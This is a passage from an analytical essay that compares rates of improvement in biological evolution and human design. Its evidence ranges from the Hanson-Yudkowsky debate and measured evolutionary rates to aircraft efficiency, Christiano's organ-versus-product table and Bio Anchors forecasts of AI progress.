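*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this question in late 2008. They were debating whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, and the answer depended partly on what had made humans so successful.

In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson described what we inherit from the past as a great stock of innovations in cells, minds, farms and industries. He argued that most of this stock is "content", the many small, separable improvements accumulated through competition. The "architecture" that holds the content, such as the basic design of a brain, changes occasionally but contributes less. He thought Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would reinvent everything from scratch, with little need for this inheritance.

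Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views at all. Two days later he wrote that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than a store of things already learned, and that it depends mostly on architecture and a few deep insights. He believed a well-designed mind would need much less data than a human, but would still need some, first from its programmers and later from a huge pool of electronic text.

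His evidence was the small difference between chimpanzees and people. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities. He also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would raise a mind well above the human level. Hanson replied that knowing a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell you how to make a car. He said selection's clumsiness implies that better architectures exist, but not that they are easy to find or that architecture matters more than content.

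Hanson's own evidence was the case of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team showed the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext, in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better computer tools to build still better ones, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The loss of funding makes the case hard to interpret, but the project resembles Reimer's keel, which also needed the work of many people.

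The chimpanzee comparison may support both views. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box, including some steps that plainly do nothing. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and get the reward more efficiently. The habit of copying faithfully counts as architecture because it is a feature of the mind. But it helps by passing on content, since a learner who skips every step that looks pointless will eventually skip a necessary one, such as a step that removes cyanide from food. A small change in the brain could then have had an enormous effect without making any one person much better at inventing.

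### A designer alone, and a designer with every book

Hanson's view implies that a designer with no library and no colleagues would achieve very little. Yudkowsky's view implies that a human in that position would struggle, but that a much better mind could infer a great deal from a few observations.

People can design simple things with little inherited knowledge. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people without teachers planned and built baskets, then refined them over later attempts. It attributes this to their reasoning about cause and effect, and adds that the less transparent a tool's design is, the harder it is to work out how someone else made it. The participants had presumably seen baskets before, so they had some inherited knowledge, but they still made a usable container at the first sitting, far faster than any process that has to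 wait for a mutation. Kayaks are more complicated, and the Polar Inuit did not reinvent them in 40 years.

A designer who can copy everything ever written starts with a large lead. Hanson thinks most of that lead is available to anyone else who can read, so a single designer would not stay ahead for long. He thought information had leaked between competitors more and more easily since the invention of farming. Yudkowsky thinks existing writing would bring a new mind up to the human level, and that the better mind would then keep improving where people could not. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026), which models populations of learners, offers some support for his view. It found that learning from others became reliably established only at intermediate ability, because weak learners had nothing reliable to copy and strong ones had little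 need to.

The written record also has gaps. Franklin's men could not learn to hunt seals from their expedition's library, because the people who knew how had never written it down.

Language models are an imperfect test of the two views, since they are trained on far more text than any person has read. The model that Lehman and colleagues used could repair five bugs at once because it had learned from changes programmers had made to real code. Its advantage over random mutation was inherited, as Hanson would expect. Anthropic's training-code task fits Yudkowsky's view better, because Anthropic's models improved greatly at it in less than a year, and the stock of human writing cannot have grown much in that time. But developers also train models on many practice problems, and what a model learns from practice also counts as content.

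## Measured rates of change in organisms and in technologies

Reimer's keel developed much faster than a helpful gene would spread, but the gene was hypothetical and its rate of spread was calculated from a formula. Biologists, archaeologists and economists have also measured how fast bodies and products change, and a few have put both on the same scale.

### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin as a unit for rates of evolution in 1949. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, per million years. In 1993 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich added the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation. *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) gives the formulas for both.

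Suppose the average beak in a population of finches grows from 10 mm to 10.2 mm in 20 years. The natural logarithm of 10.2/10 is 0.0198, and 20 years is 0.00002 million years, so the beaks changed at 990 darwins. If the beaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm and a finch generation lasts five years, they changed by 0.4 standard deviations in four generations, a rate of 0.1 haldanes.

The darwin can measure the rate of change of any size or count, including the number of components on a computer chip. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, that number at first doubled every year and later every two years. A doubling every two years is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347, per year, which is about 350,000 darwins. The doubling will not continue for a million years, but a rate per million years can describe change over a much shorter period.

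That makes the chip about 350 times as fast as the finches, but part of the gap arises because the engineers counted components instead of measuring their width. If each component becomes 1% narrower and 1% shorter, about 2% more of them fit on the same chip. Measured by component width, the chip changed at about 170,000 darwins. Similarly, if a species becomes 1% longer without changing shape, it becomes 3% heavier, so its weight evolves at three times as many darwins as its length. Haldanes avoid this problem because, in percentage terms, the population's weights also vary about three times as much as its lengths.

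### Why short intervals give high rates

Gingerich found in 1983 that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval between the two measurements grows. The usual explanation is that change reverses. If the beaks in a finch population grow in dry decades and shrink in wet ones, and never differ by more than 2% from their starting size, a biologist who compares samples taken 20 years apart might find a rate of 990 darwins. One who compares samples taken 20,000 years apart would find at most about one darwin, although the beaks fluctuated in the same way throughout.

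Evolution in the fossil record also measures slower over longer intervals. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, writes that changes in fossil series are just as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, so the measured rate falls a thousandfold. Over longer spans, he argues, change starts to accumulate again, but only as it does in a random walk. A random walk gets about ten times as far in a hundred times as many steps, so the measured rate falls to about a tenth.

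De Lisle and Svensson think biologists have read too much into these curves. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so a plot of rates against time will nearly always slope downwards, even if evolution runs at a constant rate. They found this slope in 302 records of change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, where no evolution had taken place. In more than 5,000 records of vertebrate body size, the amount of change was almost unrelated to the length of the interval, except over the very longest ones. They also tested Hansen's three modes on those records and found no strong support for them.

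Their headline figure is less reliable. They report that the spread of time intervals explains over 99% of the differences among six datasets in how strongly rate and time are related. That figure comes from a regression on only six points, and it falls to 39% without the body-size data.

The two sides disagree about what the slope means but agree that rates should be compared over equal intervals. Stockwell, Hendry and Kinnison (2003) had already advised biologists to call a rate fast or slow only relative to its interval. A rate over ten years and a rate over ten thousand years are not comparable, whether the difference comes from reversals or from arithmetic. Over equal intervals the time cancels out, so comparing rates means comparing how much each thing changed.

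### Living populations, elephants and eyes

Biologists used to think visible evolution, such as the darkening of the peppered moth in industrial areas, was rare. Andrew Hendry and Michael Kinnison helped change that view with a 1999 review of measured rates in living populations. *The pace of modern life II* (Kinnison and Hendry, 2001) describes their later database, which holds 2,649 rates in darwins and 2,151 in haldanes, from 30 animal species.

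Reviews from that period reported rates of change in living populations many orders of magnitude higher than those in the fossil record. The interval effect predicts most of this difference. If change does not accumulate, a lineage's rate measured over ten years will be 10,000 times its rate measured over 100,000 years.

Some of the change in living populations is also not genetic. Sarah Sanderson, who worked with Hendry on a recent update of the database, said in a McGill University press release that salmon have been getting smaller over the last century. Catching the biggest fish lowers the average size at once, before any gene has become rarer in the next generation, and a poor food supply can also make fish smaller without genetic change.

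For long-run change, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *The maximum rate of mammal evolution*, looked for the fastest growth in body mass that any group of mammals achieved over the last 70 million years. Their figures for land mammals are therefore minimum times:

| Increase in body mass | Generations needed | Average growth per 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.6 million | 0.29% |
| 1,000-fold | 5.1 million | 0.14% |
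| 5,000-fold | 10 million | 0.09% |

Even the fastest recorded rates of change fell as the measurement interval grew. According to the University of Bristol's *Mouse to elephant?*, mammals need at least 24 million generations to evolve from the size of a mouse to the size of an elephant, but can shrink dramatically in only 100,000. Whales needed as few as half as many generations as land mammals for a comparable increase in size.

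Biologists can greatly underestimate how long evolution takes if they ignore the interval over which a rate was measured. According to Discover's *Getting Big Takes Time*, biologists making earlier estimates extrapolated from bursts of very fast evolution in mice and concluded that a mouse-sized animal could evolve to the size of an elephant in 200,000 to 2 million generations. Those estimates were too low by a factor of 12 to 120.

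The best-known estimate for a complex organ also assumes a steady rate. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) estimated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to become an eye with a lens. They divided the path into small improvements, which Stanford University lists as 1,829 steps of no more than 1% each. Together, the steps multiply to a change by a factor of about 80 million. At 0.005% per generation, the model's rate according to *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, this takes about 364,000 generations, or 364,000 years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

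*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, though people often describe it as a computer simulation. A later re-test, *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, supports the figure in preliminary analyses, but notes that the model covers only the geometry of the eye and leaves out the nerves needed to use it.

Nilsson and Pelger called their estimate pessimistic because it assumes a change of only 0.005% per generation, which a breeder would hardly notice. But that comes to 5% per 1,000 generations, about 17 times as fast as the quickest hundredfold increase in size that Evans and colleagues found in mammals, though over fewer generations. Real evolution is usually slow because change doesn't keep going in the same direction, whereas the model assumes that selection favors sharper sight throughout. The figure of 364,000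 generations is therefore good evidence that eyes had enough time to evolve, but a poor estimate of how long they took.

### Breeding

A breeder can use foresight to keep selecting in the same direction, because he knows what he wants and measures every bird for it. The variation he selects from still arises without foresight, because he cannot produce a mutation for a bigger breast on demand and has to wait for chicks that differ.

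Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are the best-measured case. The University of Alberta keeps two strains that nobody has selectively bred, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues raised both alongside a commercial strain from 2005 on the same modern feed, so the differences between them were genetic. The university reports that after 56 days the 1957 birds averaged 905 grams, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

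From 1957 to 2005 the rate was about 32,000 darwins. It was about 33,000 in the first 21 years and 31,000 in the following 27, so the measured rate barely fell as the interval grew from 21 to 48 years. This is expected if reversals cause most of the slowdown in nature, because breeders consistently selected for larger chickens.

Chickens also suit breeders unusually well. A hen can have 120 chicks a year and a cock nearly 1,000, while a cow may have one calf. A breeder who keeps the best two of a hen's 120 chicks applies about six bits of selection, compared with one bit for wild parents with four young. Because 48 years is a short time for new mutations to appear and spread, the breeders probably relied mostly on variants that the birds of 1957 already carried, which they could select without waiting for a mutation.

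Gains in the growth rate of broiler chickens may be running out. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. But *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird growing as fast as its biology seems to allow would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds.

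Breeders also succeeded in selecting for more breast muscle. In the same 2026 article on poultry muscle, the main breast muscle makes up about 9% of a five-week-old bird's weight in the old strain and nearly 18% in a modern one. More muscle needs more oxygen, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* explains that in susceptible birds the vessels of the lungs may be too small for the extra blood, which overloads the heart. It adds that fast growth does not inevitably cause heart failure. A wild bird with that problem would leave fewer young, so natural selection would act on the heart as well as the breast muscle.

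### What products cost

Price is the most convenient measure of change in technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests which of several proposed laws best predicts future costs. It uses the inflation-adjusted unit cost and yearly production of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years.

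Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. Economists often take Wright's law as a sign that manufacturers learn by doing.

Each law was tested by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data up to some past year, predicting later costs and checking the predictions against what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind.

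The two laws did about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every five years. Then the cost also falls by 20% every five years, which fits Moore's law with a rate of about 45,000 darwins. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that the cost would keep falling. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of production falling sharply, so their data provide little evidence about which law is right about the cause.

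The costs of information technology fall much faster than those of beer or offshore gas pipelines, but along the same kind of curve. The researchers forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, a rate of decline of about 110,000 darwins. The error range for 2030 ran from 0.4 to 11 cents, so it allowed for an increase in cost.

Their sample also leans towards successes. They used all the data they could find, but only for products with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, and failed products rarely last that long. Biologists' databases, by contrast, include many populations that barely changed.

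The later study *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied the same laws to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, instead of to single products. The evidence was mixed. Two of the laws implied that progress doubles about every five years, but under Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years. Progress across a whole country may not be as regular as the change in the cost of a transistor or a solar panel.

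### Pots, arrowheads and animals

Unlike these studies, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) directly compares rates of change in organisms and artifacts. Perreault made the comparison because he noticed that researchers assumed culture changes faster than biology but had not tested the assumption.

Charles Perreault gathered 573 rates of change from archaeology, such as changes in the length of stone points, the thickness of pots, the width of clay pipe stems and the length of Iroquois longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates for animals, excluding laboratory populations and those that people had disturbed. He measured the rates in darwins because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and it is unclear what a generation of pots would be.

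The artifacts changed at a simple average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. But the artifact rates were also lower over longer intervals, as Gingerich had found for animals. Perreault thinks this partly explains why human history seems to speed up towards the present. Archaeologists can date recent objects more precisely, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals and get higher rates.

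He then fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the lines at equal intervals:

| Interval | Animals | Technologies | Technologies faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 1% change | about 1% change | no difference |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 times |

Technologies come to change more than organisms because their changes accumulate more. The comparison also uses amounts of change over equal intervals, so De Lisle and Svensson's objection to rates does not undermine it. Perreault got the same result when he counted change per generation, using 20 years for people. That test somewhat favors culture, since it gives a pot 20 years to change but gives an insect that breeds yearly only one.

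The measured gap is far smaller than Vinge's "thousands of times", but it may understate the real one. Perreault admits that he could only measure objects that archaeologists recognized as later versions of earlier ones. If a village replaced its pots with copper kettles, the pots would drop out of the data just when the technology changed most. He also could not always tell a fast change from the arrival of new people, so he kept to places where he could assume continuity of population.

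His lines also make it possible to place the chickens and the chips. The rates below are for an interval of about 50 years, and the second column converts weights and numbers into lengths, since Perreault's artifact data are all lengths, widths and the like:

| What changed | Darwins | As a length |
|---|---|---|
| A typical animal trait, on Perreault's line | 650 | 650 |
| A typical technology, on Perreault's line | 2,100 | 2,100 |
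| Weight of broiler chickens, 1957 to 2005 | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| Components on a chip, doubling every two years | 350,000 | 170,000 |

By this measure, computer chips changed about 270 times as fast as typical wild animals, and selectively bred chickens about 17 times as fast. The chickens also changed about five times as fast as the typical technology, although their breeders could not choose which mutations arose. Selecting consistently for one goal seems to produce a good deal of speed by itself. But the chips and the chickens are famous because they changed so fast, while the other two rows are averages, so the table exaggerates what most designers and breeders achieve.

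### Songs, cars and moths

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Perreault's. According to Inside Science, they measured four kinds of modern cultural product: songs on the American pop chart from 1960 to 2010, novels in English from 1840 to 1890, articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008, and cars sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. They found that these changed at about the same rate as many animal populations.

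They also found that much of modern culture hardly changes over the long run. They attribute this to "the action of some constraining force", as quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*, and suspect that the force is people's taste. A songwriter who strays too far from what listeners like will not get on the chart, much as a finch with an extreme beak may not breed.

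According to Scientific American, the animals Lambert's team chose for its comparison were Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth, another moth and a snail. Biologists had studied these populations for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen, and the team wrote that the animals represent the "upper limits to the rate of organic evolutionary change". So Lambert's team compared ordinary pop songs and cars with some of the fastest-evolving wild animals on record, whereas Perreault compared ordinary artifacts with ordinary animals.

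The gap also depends on the time span. Lambert's data cover about 50 years, and at that interval Perreault's trend lines for technologies and animals are only about three times apart. Individual animal populations differ from one another by much more than that, so a fast-evolving moth population could easily match a typical technology's rate of change. Perreault's larger gap appears only over centuries, and pop charts don't go back that far.

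The choice of units can also make the two studies' results differ. Lambert's team used haldanes, which measure change relative to existing variation. If the average car grows from 4.5 to 4.6 meters in ten years, and the average wing of a moth grows by the same 2.2%, both change at about 2,200 darwins. But car lengths have a standard deviation of perhaps half a meter, while the standard deviation of the moths' wings might be only 5% of the average. If both have one generation a year, the moth changes at 0.044 haldanes and the car at 0.02, so the moth changes more than twice as fast.

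The car's rate in haldanes also depends on what counts as a generation. If car makers release a new model every five years and each model counts as a generation, the rate rises to 0.1 haldanes, which is higher than the moth's. This was one of Perreault's reasons for avoiding the unit.

The findings can therefore be reconciled, since culture can outpace typical animals over centuries and still change no faster than the fastest moths over a few decades. Neither result measures improvement. A chart song from 2010 differs from one from 1960, but nobody designed it to score higher on some scale, and a thinner pot may be better or just cheaper. Perreault says it is unclear how far his results apply to the performance of modern information technology, where engineers were trying to raise a single measure.

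## Evolved and designed solutions compared in flight, vision and energy

Pots and pop songs can change quickly without getting better. Comparing the quality of evolved and engineered solutions requires a task that both natural selection and engineers have worked on, and a way to score the results. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began looking for such tasks in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), hoping to find patterns that would help predict how engineered intelligence will compare with evolved intelligence. One of the tasks it chose was flight.

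### How far a joule carries a kilogram

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scores two animals and nine machines in two ways. One is distance flown per unit of energy, which strongly favors small fliers. By the report's middle estimates, one kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, carries a monarch butterfly 350 kilometers and a Boeing 747 two millimeters, but the 747 weighs about half a billion times as much.

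The other score multiplies the distance by the flier's mass, and by that measure the 747 is about three times as efficient as the butterfly. The unit, kilogram-meters per joule, is hard to picture, but multiplying the score by *g*, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), gives a quantity that aircraft designers use.

In steady, level flight, lift *L* equals weight and thrust equals drag *D*, so flying a distance *d* takes *D* × *d* of work. A flier that turns a fraction *η* of the energy in its fuel or food into that work uses *D* × *d*/*η* of energy. Weight times distance divided by energy is therefore (*L*/*D*) × *η*, the lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency of the engine or muscles. A large airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and turns about 35% of its fuel energy into useful thrust, which gives a score of about 6. The group's figure for the 747 is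 also 6.

| Flier | Mass × distance / energy (kg·m/J) | Multiplied by *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.4 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 22 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,100 |

The albatross was the best flier on the 2020 list, two to eight times as efficient as the 747, the best machine. All the scores fell within two orders of magnitude, and AI Impacts suspected that something keeps fliers within that range. The formula supports this, because the efficiency *η* cannot exceed 1 and even the best sailplanes have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 70. A flier that supplies all its own energy therefore cannot score much above 70 in the last column.

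### The solar plane that reversed the result

In October 2022, AI Impacts updated its 2020 study to include the Zephyr S, an unmanned, solar-powered plane that weighs about 75 kilograms and has a wingspan of 25 meters. With the plane included, the group concluded that engineers beat evolution by two orders of magnitude.

The Zephyr's score of 1,100 is far above 70, so the calculation must leave out some of its energy. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), the plane carries 24 kilograms of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in all. In 2022 it flew 56,000 kilometers. AI Impacts divided that distance by the batteries' energy and multiplied by the plane's mass to get 111.7.

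That score counts only one battery charge for the whole flight, although the Zephyr's solar cells recharged the batteries every day. The same plane would have scored twice as high if it had stayed up twice as long.

AI Impacts also mistakenly gives the length of the flight as 26 days. According to the US Army statement it quotes, 26 days was the previous record, and the 56,000-kilometer flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. The group didn't use the length in its calculation, but it is needed to correct the result. If the Zephyr used one full charge on each of 62 nights, its score falls from 1,100 to about 18. If the motors also used as much energy by day as by night, it falls to about 9. The batteries may not have emptied every night, which would raise both figures somewhat.

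The albatross also draws energy from the wind over the sea and can travel long distances with little flapping. AI Impacts counts only the food the bird burns and says that it left out the energy fliers gain from wind and sunlight. If an albatross has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 and its muscles turn a fifth of their energy into work, it would score about 4 in still air, slightly less than the 747. The wind would then account for most of its score of 22.

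Leaving out free energy for every flier is also unfair, because a sailplane circling in rising air burns no fuel and would get an infinite score, as would a drifting dandelion seed. With more careful counting, the 747, the Zephyr and the albatross seem to be within a factor of about four of one another, and their order depends on how one counts energy from the wind and the sun.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence, partly because neither engineers nor natural selection optimized for this score alone. An albatross also has to catch squid and raise a chick, and a 747 has to carry hundreds of people at 900 kilometers an hour. McMasters and Cummings (2004), both aerospace engineers, similarly argue in *Airplane Design and the Biomechanics of Flight* that one can understand a dragonfly, a seagull or a jet only in the setting where it operates. They write that soon after the Wright brothers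 succeeded, engineers turned from the example of birds to speeds, ranges and altitudes beyond what muscles and flapping wings could provide.

### Kidneys, chips, eyes and leaves

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rougher comparison in about 2018, covering many more kinds of product. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog post, reproduces his table and credits it to him. He estimated that a human product typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance. Making the product costs a further 100 to 10,000 times as much. These are some of his estimates:

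| Human product | Compared with | Measure | Result for the human product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Calculations per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
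| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay its energy cost | 10,000 times worse |

Christiano's survey is explicitly informal, and some entries don't hold up well. In the kidney entry, he calculated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week. He had no figure for a kidney, so he guessed about half a watt from the kidneys' share of body weight. But kidneys use a lot of energy for their size, roughly 7% of a resting body's total, or nearly 6 watts. That reduces the gap from more than 300 times to about 30.

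The chip entry depends on how many calculations a brain performs, which nobody has measured. After an extensive review, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ per second, according to Astral Codex Ten. A brain uses about 20 watts. Nvidia rates the V100 at a peak of about 125 trillion low-precision calculations per second on 300 watts, and the H100, released in 2022, at about 990 trillion on 700 watts.

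| Brain's calculations per second | V100 chip, energy efficiency | H100 chip, energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about the same as the brain | 3 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 120 times worse | 35 times worse |
| 10¹⁷ | 12,000 times worse | 3,500 times worse |

The H100 is more than three times as efficient as the V100, and newer chips are more efficient still. But that improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty about the brain's efficiency, which spans a factor of 10,000. If the true figure is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, engineers have already surpassed natural selection in efficiency.

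Christiano compared the eye with a sensor from 2003 that used about ten times as much power and had a tenth of the time resolution and a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying the three shortfalls gives a factor of 10,000. He then lowered this figure because the published measurements overstated the eye's performance. For example, they gave its sharpness at the center of the visual field, although most of the field is much blurrier.

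Cameras no longer fall short of the eye in time resolution. Many phones can film at 240 frames a second, and in ordinary light people stop noticing a flicker at around 60 a second. By Christiano's method, this improvement alone would shrink the gap to about a tenth of its size. The true gain is probably smaller, because phones usually film that fast only at reduced resolution. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with a current sensor.

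### What a leaf does that a panel does not

Solar panels are the only product in Christiano's table that outperforms its natural counterpart. Panels now on sale turn more than 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, while most crops store about 1% over a year. But the result depends on whether the comparison counts storage, because plants make sugar, which keeps, while panels make electricity, which has to be used at once or stored.

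In a 2011 paper in *Science*, Robert Blankenship and colleagues compared photosynthesis with solar panels whose electricity splits water to make hydrogen, so that both produced a storable fuel. Over a year, the panels were still more efficient, at roughly 10%. Plants and algae came within a factor of two or three of the panels for short periods in ideal conditions. Plants lose much of that efficiency when fields stand bare for half the year and when leaves receive more midday sun than they can use.

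Solar panels take much longer than plants to generate as much energy as went into making them. Christiano assumed that a solar installation costs $1 per watt and converted the money into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. By this estimate, each watt of panel takes 20 kilowatt-hours to make, and the panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to generate that much, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants can double their mass in about half a day, which is about 8,000 times faster.

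Cheaper panels would hardly change this, since the payback time at 70 cents a watt would still be 2,800 days. The larger problem is that the price of an installation includes wages, land, transport and profit as well as energy. A modern panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, which is about 700 times as long as the water plants take. Most plants grow far more slowly than the water plants, and one that doubled its mass in a month would be only about 12 times as quick as the panel.

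The corrections for the kidney and the panel each reduce Christiano's estimates by about a factor of ten. They weaken the stronger claim some people drew from his table, that the gap is about the same size in every field, but they don't overturn his general finding that living things are usually more efficient on the tasks he chose.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. He writes that solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better in a few more decades. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one participant defends forecasts based on the table but calls the support for a constant gap small and fragile. The participant suggests repeating the survey with products from 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap was similar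 then. This would be a good test and would also measure how fast the gap is closing.

### Tasks on which machines win outright

The choice of tasks affects the result even more than the calculations do. Dialysis machines and artificial hearts replace failed organs, so engineers have to match an organ at the job it evolved to do. Christiano's list does not include carrying cargo or doing arithmetic.

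A cargo 747 can carry more than 100 tonnes. McMasters and Cummings calculate that a bird can weigh at most about 20 kilograms and still fly under its own power. Among birds of the same shape, heavier ones have to fly faster to stay up, so the power they need is proportional to mass^(7/6), while the power of their muscles is proportional only to mass. A bird 64 times as heavy as another needs 128 times as much power, but its muscles supply only 64 times as much. Some extinct fliers seem to have been heavier, but the largest may have relied on soaring.

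The gap is even wider in arithmetic. A person might need 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers mentally, while an H100 can do more than ten quadrillion multiplications of similar precision in that time. Per joule, the chip does hundreds of trillions of times as many. In the middle row of the chip table, the same chip is 35 times worse than the brain. Both figures can be right, because the table's figure is based on every signal the brain processes, not just finished multiplications.

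Someone who wanted the opposite result could draw up an equally unfair list of tasks, such as healing a cut, digesting grass and reproducing. No list is neutral, so an average over any list mostly reflects how its author chose the entries.

### Engines and bird muscle

Efficiency may also be the wrong comparison if a wasteful design is good enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, makes this case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Using flight as a precedent, he argues that people are wrong to treat the brain's complexity and efficiency as evidence that machines with similar abilities are far away.

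Kokotajlo suspected that the power-to-weight ratio of engines determined when people could fly. He and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, compared historical engines with the muscle of one bird species. The engines' ratio improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched the muscle's. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiments, such as the Wrights' wind tunnel tests, determined who flew first but not the decade.

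Extra power makes the design problem easier. Kokotajlo argues that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown in very crude and wasteful machines. Birds could not have evolved that way, because a bird that wasted energy would starve. Evolved fliers therefore look intricate and economical even if a simple design would also fly. The Wright Flyer fits this argument well, since it flew despite scoring far lower on efficiency than an albatross.

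But power was not enough by itself. In December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch an aircraft whose engine had about four times the power-to-weight ratio of theirs. It fell into the Potomac River. Matching bird muscle was not strictly necessary either. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, human muscle has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, yet a cyclist powered the Gossamer Condor, whose very light wing needed materials the Wrights did not have.

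These cases fit the weaker claim that power and good design can substitute for each other, so a designer with abundant power needs less insight. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent weak evidence. His data leave out many engines, and flight is only one case and may not be typical. To test the claim, someone would have to collect other inventions with an obvious biological model, including those where engineers matched the key quantity and still failed for decades.

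### Better products and faster improvement

Comparing the albatross with the Zephyr wouldn't settle whether design is faster than selection, whichever came out ahead. The quality of a product depends on where it started, how long it was improved and how fast it improved, and comparing finished products doesn't separate these factors.

Aircraft have improved far faster than flying animals did, though even in 1989 they were less efficient than the albatross. By AI Impacts' figures, the Wright Flyer had about a fiftieth of the albatross's efficiency in 1903, and the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, had more than a quarter. Aircraft thus became nearly 15 times as efficient in 86 years. Animal flight has evolved over a much longer period. Insects began to fly about 300 million years ago, according to McMasters and Cummings, and birds more than 100 million years ago.

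A better product does not show that the process behind it was faster. Solar panels convert more sunlight than leaves do, but leaves may have stopped improving long ago because a plant short of water or nitrogen gains little from catching more light. Aircraft will also improve more slowly as they approach the limits on *L*/*D* and *η*. Near such a limit, a slow process given enough time will produce almost the same performance as a fast one.

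In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used Christiano's table in forecasting when AI would match people. She put the brain at 10¹⁵ calculations a second and, partly because of the table, assumed that AI would need ten times as many. The factor of ten was her judgment of how well the designed product would compare with the brain. She also needed to estimate how fast AI developers' effective computing power, meaning computing adjusted for better methods, would grow.

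In a 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found that the Bio Anchors forecast had underestimated the growth of effective computing power. The forecast implied growth of 3.6 times a year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Most of the error came from research methods, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30% or so. Alexander estimates that effective computing power had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the actual one. Dropping the forecast's tenfold penalty for human designs being worse than nature's would have moved its date by less than two years.

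## What quantity is being compared

Aircraft became nearly 15 times as efficient between 1903 and 1989. Whether that was faster than the evolution of flying animals, and by how much, depends on what one divides the gain by. A speed-up is the improvement per unit of some resource in one process, divided by the improvement per unit of the same resource in the other:

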